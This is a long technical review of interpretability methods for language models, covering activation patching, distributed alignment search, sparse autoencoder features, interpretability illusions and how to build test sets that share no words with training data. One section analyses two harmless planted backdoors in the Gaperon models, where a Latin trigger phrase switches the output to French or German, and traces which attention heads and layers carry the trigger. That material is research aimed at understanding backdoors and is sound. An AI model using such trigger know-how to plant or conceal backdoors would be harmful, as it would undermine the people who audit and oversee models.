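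Ait Hou and Hwa's ratio also varies unevenly across layers in some models. In Llama-2-13B, it falls from 0.91 in the first layer to 0.26 at layer 10, rises to 0.48 at layer 20, and drops to 0.26 again in the last layer. Researchers therefore can't avoid the trigger-word problem just by patching at a deep enough layer.

Word overlap can distort the distances between sentences even where a probe has trouble reading the words, so checking with a probe whether a word is still there isn't enough either. Rizwan and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the input token from its activation. The probes did best in the early layers and worst around the middle, where the triplet failures peaked.

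Rizwan and colleagues acknowledge that distances don't establish what the model uses. Their experiment on model editing, which changes a model's weights to alter particular facts, comes closer to a causal test. After making 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, they tested it on prompts about other facts. The model's top prediction changed on 56.6% of prompts that shared the edit's wording and on 49.3% of prompts that didn't. Shared wording made unintended changes more likely, but they were also common without it.

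### Features that respond to a few words

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of many thousands. Each direction is a feature, and researchers often name a feature after what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. If those texts share both a word and a concept, researchers may name the feature after the concept when it responds only to the word.

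Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18% to 32% of the GPT-2 features active on an ambiguous word, depending on the layer, responded about equally to both meanings. An autoencoder with four times as many features gave nearly the same result. One feature, which a public database labels "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", responded equally to both meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. They conclude that it encodes word form. But a feature that is active on nearly half of all inputs can't be identifying any particular word, so the example is better evidence against the label than for their conclusion.

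Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that look as if they represent reasoning. Researchers usually find such features by comparing texts in which a model reasons step by step with ordinary texts. The reasoning texts also contain many words like "wait", "but" and "let", so the comparison has the same weakness as the one between "who" and "that".

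For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, Ma and colleagues chose the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. They listed the words that activated each feature most strongly, inserted three of these words into ordinary text, and measured how much the feature's activation rose. They also tried inserting short phrases, and words together with their usual context. A rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations counted as strong, and one of 0.2 to 0.5 as weak.

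Across 22 combinations, between 45% and 90% of the features responded at least weakly. In the three main models, between 23 and 66 out of 100 features responded strongly. These counts are somewhat generous, because each feature's result came from whichever kind of insertion worked best. The altered text was also compared with unaltered text, so a feature could have reacted partly to out-of-place words of any kind. Still, a feature that responds strongly to three inserted words is unlikely to be tracking reasoning.

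Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that had not responded. They had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, write two kinds of counterexample for each feature over up to ten rounds: ordinary text that activated it, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. Many features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", and none of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. This is weaker evidence than the insertion test. A persistent search might find counterexamples for almost any feature, and without an example of a feature that passes, it is hard to know how much the test's strictness contributed to the result.

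They also offer a mathematical reason why autoencoders might favour words. Training penalizes the total size of the features' activations, so that only a few are active at once. In a simplified model with perpendicular directions, the penalty reduces each activation by a fixed amount and sets anything smaller to zero. If this amount is 0.2, a cue such as "wait", with a strength of 1 along a single direction, keeps 0.8. If the rest of the reasoning signal also has a strength of 1 but is spread over 100 directions, it has only about 0.1 in each, so the autoencoder loses nearly all of it, even though the two signals were equally strong overall.

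Reasoning could therefore exist in the model without any single feature representing it. Ma and colleagues accept this and limit their conclusion to individual features that researchers select by comparing two sets of texts.

Some newer work screens out word-driven features before counting concepts. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a grader reads ten texts that strongly activate a feature. The feature passes only if one concept is the best explanation for at least six of them and no rule about surface form, such as an exact word or fixed phrase, is enough on its own. This takes less work than inserting words, but it relies on the grader noticing the pattern. If every text contains both the word and the concept, the grader can't tell from reading alone which one activates the feature.

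### A Latin phrase that switches language

In the cases so far, the trigger word stood in for a structure or a concept. With backdoors, researchers want to understand the trigger phrase itself. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that a particular phrase triggers. Gaperon, a family of mainly French and English models, has two harmless backdoors. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. Two analyses from overlapping teams in Paris examined how these backdoors work.

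In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models of three sizes. They made ten fake Latin phrases for each real one, matched for the number of tokens in each word, so that a head that responded to any Latin phrase would not stand out. They then patched each attention head's average output from runs with the real phrase into runs with a fake one. They scored each head by the change in the log probability of the first token of the French or German continuation.

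To find the heads that normally handle language, Lasnier and colleagues left out the trigger and compared English contexts with translated ones. Between three and six of the top ten language heads were also among the top ten trigger heads, depending on the model and language (Jaccard indices of 0.18 to 0.43, measuring shared heads as a fraction of all heads on either list). Two random sets of ten would share almost none. The researchers conclude that the triggers take over components the model already uses for its output language.

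However, the overlap may be partly due to the score. Both lists rank heads by how much they raise the first token of the same continuation, so a head that simply promotes French words would appear on both. In the 8B model, the three heads that overlapped most clearly for French were in layers 27 and 30 of 32, close to the output. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the overlapping heads, the models became worse at predicting German continuations, but French was almost unaffected in the 8B and 24B models. They suggest that the large amount of French in the training data gave the models other ways to predict French.

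Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, looked more closely at the French trigger in the 8B model. They scored patches by the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones, which reduces the dependence on a single output word. They divide the process into three stages:

- In roughly layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather information about the phrase at the last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.
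- In the middle layers, the signal stays at that position. Overwriting the position at any layer stops the switch to French, yet for much of this stretch linear probes classify the activations as English.
- In the last layer, the MLP block turns the signal into higher scores for French words. It accounts for about 62% of the total effect.

Kulumba and colleagues believe that in the middle layers the signal travels in directions perpendicular to the model's usual distinction between French and English, and joins the normal processing of French only at the end. The two accounts partly agree, because the clearest overlapping heads that Lasnier and colleagues found for French are also late. But between layers 8 and 30, the second analysis found that only the attention in layer 17 clearly helped, and its contribution varied a lot between prompts. The analysis did not confirm an important role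 for attention in layers 27 and 30. The studies used different comparison inputs, patches and scores, any of which could explain the discrepancy.

The evidence for a perpendicular signal is also weak. Kulumba and colleagues tried to measure the French–English direction, but in layers 16 to 29 it varied so much between sentence pairs that there was no stable direction for the signal to be perpendicular to. The probes were trained on French and English sentences, whereas a triggered prompt is English followed by Latin. A probe that had learned to identify the language of the text so far would correctly output "English", even if the model was about to switch languages.

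Studying so few triggers can still establish a good deal about those phrases. Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the nine tokens of the French trigger, which broke up its three words. The share of prompts on which the model favoured French fell from 98% to 12%, so having the right tokens was not enough. Reordering the whole words had much less effect. Four of the five new orders still worked at least 96% of the time, and complete reversal worked 70% of the time.

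Neither analysis can establish how backdoors work in general, or even how language switches do. The French and German triggers differ in wording, target language and how much of that language was in the training data. Kulumba and colleagues estimate that German made up less than 1% of the training tokens, and their results for the German trigger were too noisy to interpret. If the two triggers behave differently, any of the three differences could be responsible. To separate them, researchers would need a model with several unrelated phrases that all cause a switch to French. They could then check whether the same heads matter for every phrase, much as testing "what" and "the boy" shows whether a head responds only to "who".

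## Why trained search methods fit words instead of structure

Patching a whole activation also transfers the identity of the trigger word, so researchers who want to isolate grammatical number or an open dependency often look for a single direction in activation space instead. The main method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns this direction from example sentences. The direction it finds can therefore depend on the words in those sentences.

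### How the search works

Take "The author near the senators" as the base input and "The authors near the senators" as the source. Syntax studies use the one-dimensional version of DAS, which goes like this:

1. Freeze the model's weights and choose a site, such as the residual stream at "senators" after a middle layer.
2. Start from a random direction a, a vector of length one.
3. Run the model on both inputs and measure how far each activation at the site extends along a. This number is the activation's coordinate.
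4. Give the base activation the source's coordinate, leave everything at right angles to a as it was, and let the model finish processing the base input.
5. Adjust a slightly so that the source's word, "are", becomes more likely. Repeat with other pairs.

If f(b) and f(s) are the two activations, the altered activation is:

f(b) + (f(s) · a − f(b) · a) a

For example, if the coordinate is 2 for the base and −1 for the source, the intervention adds −3a. Training looks for the direction that minimizes this loss, summed over the training pairs:

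L(a) = − Σ ln p′(y | b ← s)

Here y is the source's word and p′ is the probability after the intervention, as in the ODDS formula.

The loss depends only on the probability of y, so any direction that makes "are" likely on the training pairs gives a low loss. The direction might distinguish plural subjects from singular ones, or only "authors" and "guards" from "author" and "guard". It might pass grammatical number on to the layers that choose a verb form, or just point from "is" toward "are" in the unembedding. If the training data contain only a few nouns and two verbs, these directions could all have similarly low loss, and the search could end at any of them or at a mixture.

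### Many values, few words

DAS fits one value for each dimension of the residual stream. The three smallest Pythia models that Arora and colleagues studied have 128, 256 and 512 dimensions, and larger models have more. They trained each direction on 400 examples, in 100 steps of four examples each. Kumon and Yanaka used the same settings, and saw largely the same trends when they changed the learning rate or used 50 or 200 steps.

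The 400 examples also contain less information than 400 independent examples would. Arora and colleagues generated 200 pairs and used each in both directions. The sentences came from templates that recombine words from existing test suites of fewer than 50 items each. No test sentence appeared in the training data, but both sets came from the same templates and word lists, so a direction tied to those words could pass the test.

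Most of the improvement also came very early in training. In the 512-dimensional model, the average ODDS on separate tuning sentences rose from almost zero to 7.21 after 25 steps (100 examples), and reached only 7.55 by the end.

The number of fitted values can't be the whole explanation, because a linear probe fits about as many to the same data. A probe can also pick up on particular nouns, but its training uses only the activations and two class labels. DAS training passes gradients back from the output word through all the later layers, so the choice of output word directly affects which direction it finds. Arora and colleagues suggest that this access to the model's output accounts for much of DAS's advantage in their comparison.

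### The "dog" and "give" test

That 2024 comparison tested seven methods on 29 tasks. Besides DAS and the probe, these were the difference between the two classes' average activations, linear discriminant analysis (which also adjusts for how activations vary within a class), two methods that ignore the labels, and a random direction. For each method, Arora and colleagues took the ODDS at the best position in the sentence for each layer, then averaged across layers.

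They also tested every method on a control task with arbitrary labels, for which the model has no real mechanism. The inputs stayed the same, but "dog" and "give" replaced the correct output words. In a task about gender agreement, for example, "John walked because" should continue with "dog" and "Jane walked because" with "give". Selectivity is a method's score on the real task minus its score on the control task, again using the best position at each layer.

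These are the averages for Pythia 1B, with an untrained swap of the whole activation added for comparison:

| Method | Score on real tasks | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between averages | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| k-means clustering (no labels) | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| Principal component analysis (no labels) | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.29 | 0.36 |
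| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Whole activation, untrained | 4.23 | 4.29 |

DAS has almost three times the probe's score but lower selectivity. Its two figures imply that its control score averaged at least 7.4 at the positions where it did best on the real tasks. A score of 7.4 means that DAS changed the odds between "dog" and "give" by a factor of about 1,600, although nothing in English connects these words with the grammatical contrasts in the inputs. A high DAS score is therefore poor evidence that the model has a mechanism linking the inputs to the output words.

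The probe was more selective than DAS on 19 of the 29 tasks, including all those on negative polarity and on singular and plural. For one kind of filler-gap sentence ("I know what the uncle grabbed"), DAS scored 10.69 and the probe 3.61, but DAS had a selectivity of 1.23, against 2.51 for the probe. DAS was more selective on all four tasks about recognizing subordinate clauses. It was also slightly more selective on average in the three smallest models.

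The reversal doesn't prove that the probe found the right mechanism or that DAS found the wrong one. Arora and colleagues trained DAS afresh on the control labels, so its success there shows that it can fit those labels, but not that it did the same kind of fitting when the labels were "is" and "are". The probe could not have fit the words "dog" and "give" themselves, because renaming the two classes doesn't change its training data.

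Selectivity also can't rule out lexical overfitting, because the control task changes the output words but not the input vocabulary. Suppose DAS found a direction that works only for the nouns "author" and "guard". If the model links those nouns to "is" and "are" but not to "dog" and "give", the direction could be highly selective and still fail on the noun "key".

DAS found some effect even in an untrained model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) replaced the straight direction used in DAS with flexible non-linear maps, and proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, such maps can match any network to any algorithm. In randomly initialized language models, swaps made through these maps gave the predicted answer 100% of the time on the "John and Mary" task, even though the models could not do the task. The proof doesn't apply to linear methods such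 as DAS, but it shows that successful swaps mean little unless something limits what the search can fit. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps were enough once the models had trained for longer, so the complexity of the map does carry some information.

### Dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes arithmetic that would explain how a swap can push a model toward "give" when neither input makes that word likely. A direction can combine two unrelated components. The two inputs differ along the first, but this difference has no effect on the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, meaning that its value is normally the same for both inputs.

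Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third value. Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5:

- The base has hidden values (1, 0, 1) and the source has (5, 0, 5).
- Take the direction halfway between the first and second values, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The coordinates are 1/√2 and 5/√2.
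- Swapping the coordinate adds (2, 2, 0) to the base, which gives (3, 2, 1).
- The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the source's number had gone through the network.

The swap didn't change the third value, the only one the network normally uses. It used a difference in the first value, which doesn't affect the output, to activate the second, which is always zero in normal operation. Swapping the first or second value alone would not have changed the output.

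In the "dog" and "give" test, the first ingredient could be any difference between singular and plural inputs, and the second could be a direction that favours "give" over "dog". This is an inference from the arithmetic, as Arora and colleagues did not split their directions into these two ingredients.

Testing on new vocabulary would not expose a dormant pathway, which is a different problem from lexical overfitting. Swaps that use a dormant pathway could work on every word and still misrepresent how the model normally computes its answer. To detect one, researchers have to check whether the direction still works without its ineffective part, or whether swapping the whole component has an effect.

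Makelov and colleagues made both checks in GPT-2 small on the "John and Mary" task, which requires information about whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Earlier work had found that attention heads pass this information on and that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction inside that block and another in the residual stream after it. The first column of results gives the average fall in the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, where a fall of more than 100% means the model tends to favour the wrong name.

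| What the patch swaps | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping the whole MLP activation did not reduce the logit difference, but swapping one direction within it removed almost half. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They expect it to be common in MLP blocks, because at least three-quarters of the dimensions in GPT-2 small's MLP activations have no effect on the block's output. They regard the residual-stream direction as genuine, and further experiments on the mechanism supported this. Swapping that direction also worked better than swapping the whole residual-stream activation, so a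 DAS score above the whole-activation score is a warning sign but not proof of an illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their strongest evidence is that swaps in the MLP changed between 0.0% and 4.2% of answers, although the model gets 91.6% of the original questions right. By the usual standard for DAS, a search with rates this low has found no relevant structure, so there was no convincing result to mislead anyone. In their own replication, swaps changed about 4% of answers in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream.

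Wu and colleagues also object to the logit metric. If a swap lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, but the model behaves just as before. The real case was less extreme, since the average logit difference was 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall would bring a typical prompt down to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues defend the metric by arguing that several components often share a job, and that three with effects of this size would together change the answer. Both arguments have merit. The direction clearly affected the output, but researchers who required swaps to change the answer would not have reported it as a discovery.

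Another objection is that the check for ineffective parts can reject good directions. In the toy network, Wu and colleagues applied it to the third hidden value, which carries the real signal. Removing the ineffective part left only 20% of the effect, and the output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The effect shrank because they used the remaining vector at its reduced length. Rescaled to length one, as a swap along a direction requires, the vector gives an output of 5. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled check, because only one direction can affect the output of such a small network. The toy example therefore neither discredits the check nor shows that it works. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction between real and dormant directions artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden values would exchange their roles.

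The exchange touches on overfitting once, in discussing an experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction probably works for no other facts and may only return the source's answer. They say researchers should train DAS on many examples and test it on different ones.

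Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) take a position closer to that of Makelov and colleagues, though their paper, *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, shares an author with the reply. They show that interventions often produce activations the model would never produce by itself. For example, if the natural activations fill a circle of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of its rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point gives a point √2 r from the centre, outside the circle. They measured such departures for DAS, patching with average differences, and sparse autoencoders.

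Grant and colleagues consider these departures harmless if later layers ignore them, and harmful if they activate hidden pathways or change behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure. They stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. Activating a dormant pathway doesn't undermine the claim that a direction can change the model's answer, but it is a serious objection to the claim that the model normally uses that direction.

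### A learned carry that did not transfer

Learned interventions can also fail on new examples for reasons unrelated to vocabulary. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the carry when Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, does addition. For example, no carry enters the tens column in 4,235 + 1,342 = 5,577. If a swap made the model act as if there were one, only the tens digit should change, making the answer 5,587.

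Dalton used Boundless DAS, a version that also learns how many directions to swap, and trained it on 1,024 pairs of problems. On 64 held-out pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) in the model version that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, and for eight pairs (12.5%) in the final version. The swapped region took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions, so the search had many dimensions to work with.

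This failure to generalise is not lexical, because the held-out problems were of the same kind as the training problems and Dalton did not reserve any digits or words for the test. The search may never have found a usable carry, since success was just as low on the pairs used to choose between training runs, at 3.1% and 9.4%. Activation patching, which involves no training, did no better. On 64 pairs, replacing the activations of the eight tokens before the relevant column never produced the complete predicted answer. Either the model has no carry that these swaps can isolate, or Dalton intervened in the wrong places.

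### What patching avoids and what it inherits

Activation patching has no trained parameters, so it can't overfit to the training words as DAS can. Kumon and Yanaka chose it as their main method for this reason, and in their tests it still worked on new vocabulary, while DAS did not.

But any bias in the researcher's choice of trigger words and metric also biases the patching results. More data of the same kind would make those results more precise without removing the bias.

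Choosing components after a sweep is also a mild form of fitting. A researcher who patches hundreds of attention heads and reports the three with the highest scores has selected heads that suit the sentences tested. Their scores tend to be somewhat lower on new sentences, even if they are the right heads.

DAS has an advantage in precision. If a head's output contains both grammatical number and the identity of the noun, patching the whole head can't separate them, but a well-chosen direction could. In Wu and colleagues' example from the "John and Mary" task, swapping whole activations in one part of the attention layers never transferred the correct name, while DAS transferred it 13% of the time.

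A DAS direction also has to meet a stricter condition than patching to work on new words. A direction learned from "author" and "authors" stays fixed when the test moves to "key" and "keys", so it works only if the model encodes the number of both nouns along the same direction. Patching inserts a whole new activation from "The keys near the cabinet", so it can succeed even if the model encodes the number of each noun differently, as long as the information passes through the same component. Stable patching scores therefore support the claim that a component matters for many words, but not the stronger claim that it represents their number in the same way.

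## Test sets that share no words with the training data

The usual safeguard against overfitting is to test a finding on examples that the search never used. This gives little protection when the new sentences only recombine old words, as in Arora and colleagues' study. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which studies how the unembedding develops during training, uses 320 agreement prompts that combine 20 nouns, in singular and plural, with eight phrases such as "to the cabinet". Each noun appears in 16 prompts, so a random half of the set almost certainly contains all 20 nouns. Every prompt also has the same two candidate answers, "is" and "are". A finding that held only for these nouns, or only for these two verbs, would therefore pass a test on the other half. He and colleagues used such a split to check which features of the unembedding matter for agreement, and they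 point out that it doesn't test transfer to new tokens.

Words shared between training and evaluation can account for an entire result. Sutter and colleagues got perfect swaps on the "John and Mary" task even in a randomly initialized model that couldn't do the task, using an ordinary split that allowed the same names in both sets. When they used completely different names in the two sets, they could no longer find a map that worked for the random model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still worked perfectly and a linear one worked reasonably well.

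Sharing even one word per test example with the training data may inflate a probe's accuracy. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) describe a 2020 experiment in which a probe on BERT had to decide whether one word names a category that includes the other, as "bird" includes "robin". Accuracy was above 90% when only the category word was absent from the training data, but below 60%, close to chance, when both words were absent.

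### How to build a disjoint set

Researchers have to plan a lexically disjoint test set before they generate any sentences. For an agreement study, the procedure could be:

1. Divide the nouns into two lists, with all forms of a word ("key", "keys", "Key") on the same list.
2. Fill the templates for the training set from one list and those for the test set from the other. If the examples come from existing text, discard any that mix the lists.
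3. Keep both members of a minimal pair, and any copy with base and source swapped, in the same set.
4. Run the intact model on the test sentences and check that it gives the right answers.

Different forms of the same word are easy to overlook when splitting data. He et al. trained probes to predict whether a token belongs to a category, such as animals, from its column in the unembedding. Under a random split, 37% of the positive test tokens had another form of the same word in the training set. Keeping all forms of a word in the same set lowered median accuracy in a small Pythia model only from 87% to 84%, but accuracy dropped to chance for one of the 35 categories, which had just 24 tokens from 14 words. *Decrypting Cryptic Crosswords* (2021) used a cruder rule that needs no dictionary, putting all answers with the same first two letters in the same set. This kept "abdicate" and "abdicates"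 together.

If a test example contains two relevant words, neither should appear in the training data. Cao and colleagues discard every pair that combines a word from the training list with one from the test list, so once "body" and "leg" are in the training data, neither "bodies" nor "legs" can appear in the test. Keeping each pair in only one set is not enough. When He and colleagues did this for questions like "Which is greater, 64 or 84?", 64 could still appear in both sets, paired with different numbers. Their probe reached at least 86% even on an untrained network, probably because it had learned a value for each number.

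Leakage between the training and test sets can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) trained probes to detect whether a text contradicts what the model remembers. The dataset contained two versions of each example, one with a contradiction and one without. A random split often put one version in the training set and its near-copy, with the opposite label, in the test set. Accuracy at one layer was 24%, far below chance, and rose to 56% when Yen kept both versions in the same set.

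The model's accuracy matters because an intervention can't transfer a distinction that the model doesn't make. He and colleagues found that the fully trained Pythia-6.9B preferred the right verb on all of their simple prompts, 91% of prompts like "The author that the senators admire", and only 75% of prompts like "The author that admires the senators". A researcher who moved from the simple prompts to this last type would test many sentences on which the model itself fails.

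Even when a model answers correctly, its preference for the right answer can vary in strength. Suppose the model prefers the right verb by 8 to 1 with old nouns but only by 2 to 1 with new ones, for both singular and plural subjects. A swap that transferred everything would have an ODDS of ln (8 × 8), or about 4.2, on the old nouns and ln (2 × 2), or about 1.4, on the new ones. The drop would look like overfitting even though the transfer was complete in both cases. Researchers should therefore compare each score with the score that a complete transfer would get on the same sentences.

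### What to hold out

Vocabulary is only one of the things that can differ between the two sets.

| What changes | Example | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Content words | "author" in training, "key" in the test | The finding holds only for particular nouns or verbs |
| Trigger words | "who", then "what" | A component responds to a single trigger word |
| Output tokens | "is" and "are", then "has" and "have" | A direction only makes one word more likely than another |
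| Sentence templates | "The author near the senators", then "The author that the senators admire" | The finding depends on a fixed word order or position |
| Constructions | Embedded questions, then clefts | A mechanism for one construction passes for a general one |
| Languages | English, then French | The finding depends on English word forms or word order |

In an agreement study, the subject noun is both a content word and the trigger, so the test set must use different subject nouns from the training data. For filler-gap dependencies, the test set needs new fillers as well as new nouns and verbs.

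A finding can fail on a new construction or language even if the method is sound, because the model may have separate mechanisms for questions and clefts, or for English and French. In that case, the finding is correct for the data it came from, and only the claim that it is general is wrong.

### An example with two noun lists

Suppose a researcher trains a DAS direction on phrases like "The author near the cabinet", with "is" and "are" as outputs. The training nouns (list A) include "author", "guard", "pilot" and "doctor". The test nouns (list B) include "key", "table", "child" and "mouse". The intact model chooses the right verb for both lists. The table gives invented ODDS scores for three directions training might find.

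| Test | Direction for grammatical number | Direction for list A nouns | Direction from "is" to "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| List A, "is" and "are" | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| List A, "has" and "have" | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| List B, "is" and "are" | 3.9 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| List B, "has" and "have" | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

An ordinary held-out set would contain only sentences like those in the top row, where all three directions score the same. The direction for list A nouns effectively turns "author" into "authors", and later layers then choose the matching form of any verb, so this direction passes the test with new verbs but fails with new nouns. The direction from "is" to "are" encodes only the choice between those two words, so it passes with new nouns but fails with new verbs.

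The bottom row alone would show that something is wrong with both faulty directions, but not what. Kumon and Yanaka's test set has the same problem because it changes words and templates together, so either change could cause a drop in the score.

Crossing the two changes avoids this. *Morphological Inflection* (2023) did so for systems that produce a word form from a dictionary form and a set of grammatical features, such as "plural". These are the average accuracies for Arabic with large training sets:

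| | Feature set seen in training | New feature set |
|---|---|---|
| Word seen in training | 79.5% | 49.1% |
| New word | 77.3% | 41.9% |

New words lowered scores by between two and seven percentage points, while new feature sets lowered them by at least 30. If a test had changed both at once, a researcher would have seen only the fall from 79.5% to 41.9% and might have blamed the new words.

### Reading the result

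The possible outcomes support different inferences. "High" and "low" here are relative to the score of a complete transfer.

| Old words | New words | Model on new words | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Right | The finding extends to these new words, though both lists may share a cue |
| High | Low | Right | The method fitted the old words, or the model handles the new ones differently |
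| High | Low | Wrong | There is no correct behaviour to transfer, so the test can't assess the method |
| High | High | Wrong | The intervention can force the output, but this doesn't explain how the model normally chooses it |
| Low | High | Right or wrong | Noise or a fault in the old sentences is likely, and the test needs repeating with other lists |
| Low | Low | Right | The search found no working mechanism at this site, so there is no finding to generalize |
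| Low | Low | Wrong | The test is uninformative about both the method and the mechanism |

Researchers should apply the original finding, unchanged, to the new words. Rerunning the search on the new words and comparing the two results can be misleading, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token occurred in the training data, then used Conmy and colleagues' automated search to find the connections that five Pythia models need for copying. In this task, the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D" and later "A B C", and has to produce "D".

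The search selected different connections for each band. But repeated searches within a single band also selected different connections, so much of the apparent specialization for common or rare words was due to the search. Connections found for one band also helped on the others. In all models except the smallest, a core of connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the performance. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement had a similar result.

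To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue. The tests distinguished the two mechanisms. Their result is encouraging for claims about which components matter, but it doesn't extend to DAS directions, because they didn't test individual directions inside a component.

### Limits of the test

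Function words have few substitutes. English has thousands of nouns but only a handful of question words, and Kumon and Yanaka had just two polarity items. Researchers can train on "any" and test on "ever", then do the reverse, but testing two words tells them little about polarity items in general. Swapping "who" for "what" also can't rule out that a component merely detects question words.

Invented words add to the content words available for test sets. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) used a program to replace content words with pseudowords that matched them in length and in typical letter and sound patterns. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) instead shuffled real words within detailed grammatical categories, so that plural nouns replaced plural nouns, which preserved agreement. Shuffling removes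 the usual associations between words but reuses the same vocabulary, so a test set that shares no words with the training data would need replacements from a separate list.

Both recipes keep function words because a model can't have learned that an invented word licenses "any". Invented nouns and verbs can also make a task harder. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compared grammars based on hierarchical structure with artificial ones based on word order. Models did better on the hierarchical grammars even with nonsense words, but by a smaller margin than in ordinary English.

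A new test word may also have a vector very similar to that of a training word. If "author" is in the training data, "writer" is a weaker test than "key", because a direction that fits "author" may also fit nearby vectors. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), a study of how models choose between "a" and "an", measured the cosine similarity between embeddings and their nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. The similarity averaged about 0.7 for real words and about 0.2 for artificial embeddings sampled to resemble them in other respects. Researchers could report the cosine similarity between each test noun and its nearest training noun.

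Two lists can share a cue even if their words are very different. "Authors", "guards", "keys" and "tables" all end in "s", so a direction that detects this ending would pass a test on the new nouns. List B includes "children" and "mice" because such a direction would fail on them. This check only works if the researcher thinks of the cue before building the list.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, found this problem in question answering. They ranked models trained on SQuAD, a standard dataset, by how little they relied on five known shortcuts, and compared this ranking with the models' performance on SQuAD's own validation set and on other datasets. The rank correlation was 0.70 for the validation set but 0.09 for Natural Questions, a commonly used out-of-distribution (OOD) dataset, so in this case the unfamiliar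 data were worse at revealing shortcuts. Part of the explanation is that models trained on the OOD datasets often relied on the same shortcuts as models trained on SQuAD.

Average scores on small test sets are noisy. Suppose scores for individual pairs have a standard deviation of 2. With 50 independent pairs, the average has a standard error of 2/√50, or 0.28. Swapping base and source gives 100 examples, and treating them as independent would reduce the calculated standard error to 0.20. But if the two copies of a pair always have the same score, the standard error is still 0.28. If the 50 pairs use only five nouns and all the variation comes from the noun, the standard error is 2/√5, or 0.89.

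A clustered bootstrap accounts for this dependence by repeatedly drawing whole groups of related examples, such as all sentences with the same noun, and measuring how much the average changes. Yen grouped statements by the person they described, which hardly changed the interval because the 67 positive examples concerned 63 different people. Grouping would matter far more for templates that reuse a few nouns hundreds of times.

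### When familiar data hide a difference

Before the recent work on syntax, researchers were already concerned that interpretations might fail on unfamiliar data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types. They then simplified the models, as researchers often do before interpreting a model. One method compressed the vectors that an attention head uses to decide where to attend by keeping only the few dimensions that varied most on training data.

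When reduced to four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket structures from the training data, even when the bracket types were different. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Testing only with new bracket types, the equivalent of new words, would not have revealed this problem.

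Simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues forced the head to attend to a single position, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on deeply nested brackets. In larger models trained on Java code, compressing an attention head usually changed more predictions in other programming languages than in Java. Deeper nesting within Java produced no clear gap, so unfamiliar data don't always reveal a difference.

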